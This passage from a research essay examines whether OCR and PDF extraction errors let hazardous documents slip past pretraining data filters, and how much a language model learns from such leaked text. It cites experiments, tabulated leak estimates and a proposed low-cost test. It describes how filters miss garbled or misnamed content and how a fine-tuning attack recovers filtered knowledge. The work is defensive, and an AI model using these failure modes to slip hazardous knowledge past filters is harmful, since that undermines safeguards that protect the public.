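*Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on finding Latin passages in old books. Text-only models scored more than 14 points lower with raw OCR output than with a corrected version. Models that relied on the raw text did worse than the best model that used only page images.

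Translation suffered much less in *When Simpler Is Better* (2026), a study of medieval Latin manuscripts. The average character error rate was 31%. At that rate, an exact search would find a 12-letter term only about 1% of the time. Yet a perfect transcription raised the translation score only from 26.0 to 27.9 on ChrF, which measures how closely a translation's characters match those of a reference. The result probably makes the noisy text look better than it was. Both scores are low, so there was little quality to lose, and the error rate counted the OCR engines' changes to the manuscripts' spelling as errors even where they helped the translation. Translating a passage is also different from learning facts from it during training.

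How much a model learns from text the filter misses also depends on the kind of extraction error. When an extractor interleaves two columns, it breaks up the sentences but leaves the words intact, so a blocklist should still work while a model learns less. If a font fault misspells one key term throughout an otherwise clean paper, the blocklist misses the term every time, but a model can still learn the method and perhaps work out the term from context.

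*When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) warns that vision-language models may silently correct or complete a historical document when transcribing it. If such a model replaced "tulip" with "turnip" throughout a paper, a filter for tulips could miss the transcript, and a language model trained on it would learn a tulip method under the wrong name.

### How damaged scanned text usually is

Much scanned text may be only lightly damaged. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, nearly all of it OCR text from the Internet Archive, which the developers used to train language models from scratch. They searched for four visible faults: a stray symbol inside a word, a digit joined to a letter, a capital letter in the middle of a word, and a word of four or more letters with no vowel. These faults appeared in 1.83% of the scanned words and 0.26% of the words in a clean,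 transcribed collection. The developers treated the faults in the clean collection as false alarms and subtracted that rate, which gave an estimate of 1.57% for real damage. They found no document that was mostly noise.

If only 1.57% of words were wrong, a filter would miss few terms. A 12-letter term would come through intact about 96% of the time, assuming independent errors and an average word length of five letters. But the true share of wrong words must be higher, because the developers had already filtered the text line by line, and their four checks would catch "tulip" misread as "tu1ip" but not as "tuhp" or "turnip". The average also doesn't show how bad the worst documents are.

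### Training on badly extracted text

Poznanski and colleagues ran the most relevant training experiment, which compared two extractions of the same papers. One was peS2o, whose text came from Grobid and some cleaning rules. They produced the other by running olmOCR on the original PDFs. They then took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from before mid-training and mid-trained it on 50 billion tokens of one version or the other.

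| Test | What it measures | Grobid text | olmOCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions from web searches | 29.4 | 29.1 |
| ARC Challenge | School science questions | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| DROP | Reading a passage and reasoning about it | 42.3 | 43.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 57.4 | 62.6 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 58.3 | 58.0 |
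| Average | | 53.9 | 55.2 |

HellaSwag accounts for about 70% of the total improvement, though Poznanski and colleagues emphasise the gains on ARC Challenge and DROP. Scores hardly changed on MMLU and Natural Questions, the two tests that depend most on stored facts.

Ordinary parsing errors may not stop a model from learning facts, since the model learned as much from the older text as from the better text. But research papers may contribute little to scores on these two tests in either version, because neither test focuses on the details found in such papers. The older text also wasn't badly damaged, since Grobid works only on files with a text layer.

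Scans seem to hurt a model's performance more. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. According to Gadget Review's *Talkie Is a Vintage LLM AI Time Machine*, OCR text gave the model only 30% of the performance that human transcriptions would have given, and cleaning the text with simple search-and-replace rules raised this to 70%. These percentages come from a news report and are hard to interpret without a definition of performance. If they are roughly right, uncleaned OCR text still teaches a model something, and simple cleaning recovers more than half of the lost performance.

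Todorov and Colavizza compared models trained on OCR text with models trained on corrected text, but only for words that occurred at least five times in both versions. Their comparison therefore could not detect the loss of a rare technical term that OCR garbled every time, which is the kind of loss that matters most for hazardous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make their filtered models even more ignorant by training them on false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, rewrite the proxy papers with wrong facts. One version had changes meant to escape a non-expert's notice, while the other was radically altered and repeatedly referred to school-level cell biology. Training on these documents often raised the models' scores on proxy knowledge instead of lowering them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar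 enough with biology to use shortcuts in the test questions.

A paper full of misread numbers has the wrong facts but the right vocabulary and setting, so it might raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test without giving it any usable knowledge. A developer who tested the model only with multiple-choice questions could then overestimate how much hazardous knowledge it learned from text the filter missed.

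### How much the miss rate matters

Two sets of experiments vary how much text a filter lets through, and their results seem at first to disagree. O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of blocklist-only and two-stage filtering. The unfiltered model averaged 39.7% on the two proxy tests, and the four filtered models averaged between 29.9% and 31.0%. Letting the classifier return some documents to the corpus changed the average by about one percentage point, although many of those documents may have been harmless.

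Rathi and Radford's label-flipping test points to a stronger effect, because the first small increases in error weakened filtering the most. Their token classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping a tenth of its labels would raise this to about 19% and let through a tenth of the medical tokens it had caught. Even a low miss rate (the share of hazardous text that a filter fails to catch) could therefore matter a lot.

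Much of the disagreement probably comes from the two experiments using different measures. Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicted medical text, which can reveal small gains in ability. The filtered models in the other experiment scored close to chance on the cloze test, where a small amount of knowledge would hardly show. Their scores are evidence against large leaks but don't rule out small ones.

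Random flips let through isolated tokens from medical passages throughout the corpus and also remove harmless tokens. OCR errors are more likely to let some papers through whole while the filter removes others completely. Neither experiment tested missed papers of this kind, so it is unclear which kind of miss would teach a model more.

### A yardstick for leaks

The simulated attack by O'Brien and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much leaked text would matter. The attack trained the model twice on the proxy papers, which total about 150 million tokens. For a model of this size, that did not make up for everything filtering had removed. A leak well below 150 million tokens should teach a similar model less.

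The next table applies this to the 805 billion PDF tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining blend. The hazardous shares and miss rates are assumptions, because no one has published either figure for PDFs.

| Hazardous share of PDF tokens | 2% missed | 10% missed | 30% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.6 million | 8 million | 24 million |
| 0.1% | 16 million | 80 million | 240 million |
| 1% | 160 million | 800 million | 2.4 billion |

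If only 0.01% of the PDF text is hazardous, even a poor filter lets through an amount less than a fifth of the yardstick. At 1%, a filter that misses just 2% of the hazardous text lets through more text than the whole proxy collection contains. The lower shares seem more realistic for a narrowly defined hazard, since most papers in biology and chemistry have nothing to do with weapons. A broad definition, like the one behind the proxy collection, could make the share much higher.

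The measure is lenient because every model in the attack learned something from the papers. Fine-tuning settings also differ from pretraining settings, and 150 million tokens may have less effect when spread through trillions of others than when concentrated.

Model size adds more uncertainty. Rathi and Radford suggest that sufficiently large models might pick up dangerous abilities from a few samples that slip through a filter, although filtering became more effective with size in their own experiments, which went up to 1.8 billion parameters. They also mention that researchers could get some basic French out of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, even though its training data was English pages with occasional scraps of French. A precise technical fact may be harder to pick up from scraps than French, which has many regular patterns.

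### Recalling a fact and carrying out a procedure

The proxy benchmark tests factual knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that real capability in this area may also require skills such as interpreting images and using software tools. A model could therefore learn enough from leaked papers to score higher without becoming much more useful to someone trying to carry out the work.

Extraction errors probably damage procedures more than single facts. To answer "How cold should the store be?", a model needs one number from the tulip paper. To guide someone through the whole winter, it may need ten details, such as the packing material and the date to bring the bulbs out. If the model has a 90% chance of learning each detail correctly, independently of the others, it has only about a 35% chance of getting all ten right. This calculation probably overstates the safety benefit for a capable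 model, which can fill in routine steps from general gardening knowledge. It might need only the one or two unusual details, and other papers may repeat those.

Some evidence suggests that limited exposure teaches a model vocabulary before usable knowledge. Rathi and Radford report that their filtered models could produce medical words when the prompt contained them, but almost always used them wrongly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These models had presumably seen some medical text that the filter missed, along with harmless uses of the same words. The largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, so a much larger model might learn more from the same text.

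### Why leaks may be small

The best argument that leaks don't matter much is that full papers repeat their key terms, so random errors rarely hide a paper from the filter until its text is very bad. By then the numbers and instructions are likely to be damaged too, which would make the paper a poor source for the model. Such a paper would also usually be one document among millions, whereas a model in the simulated attack could train on thousands of clean papers twice.

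This argument is convincing for random errors in long papers. It is weaker for short documents that mention their subject only once, for errors that repeat every time a term appears, and for readable tables that never mention their subject.

### Why better OCR may raise the stakes

Better OCR weakens the idea that unreadable text is harmless, because a developer can make such text readable later. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports using a newer OCR service to reread 358 damaged library books. The new text averaged 0.23 on the paper's measure of garbling, compared with 0.91 for the existing text. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), which describes a Slovene model, reports repeating the OCR on scans from the national library because some of the old text was poor.

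Better OCR helps the filter too, if the developer reruns the filter on the new text. The filter should then catch many papers that it missed before, because the new text restores their key terms. Fewer hazardous documents would get through, but each one could teach a model more, since the remaining misses would include accurate tables that are hard to classify without their context and fluent pages on which the OCR model chose the wrong word for the subject.

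Checks for garbled text would miss these cases. The Agaram team read a sample of documents and found interleaved columns in three of the ten OCR documents that their score had passed. None of their rules could detect an error that turned one valid Tamil word into another.

The argument from repetition seems stronger for long papers, where better OCR will probably reduce leaks overall if developers filter the new text. But better OCR may well increase what a model learns from tables and short documents that the filter misses.

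### An inexpensive test

A developer could use the proxy papers to test the effect of extraction errors directly. The published filter learned from most of the 24,453 papers, so the developer would first train a new filter on half of them. They would then turn the other half into worn-looking page images, run OCR on them and apply the new filter to the output. Finally, they would fine-tune one copy of a filtered model on only the OCR text that the filter missed, and a second copy on clean versions of the same papers. The difference between the two copies would show how much OCR errors limit learning.

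This would cost very little by the field's standards. At ten pages per paper and olmOCR's price of $190 per million pages, the OCR would cost about $25. Each fine-tuning run would use fewer papers than the original attack, which took about 17 hours. Testing how the result changes with model size would cost far more, because the developer would have to train larger filtered models from scratch.
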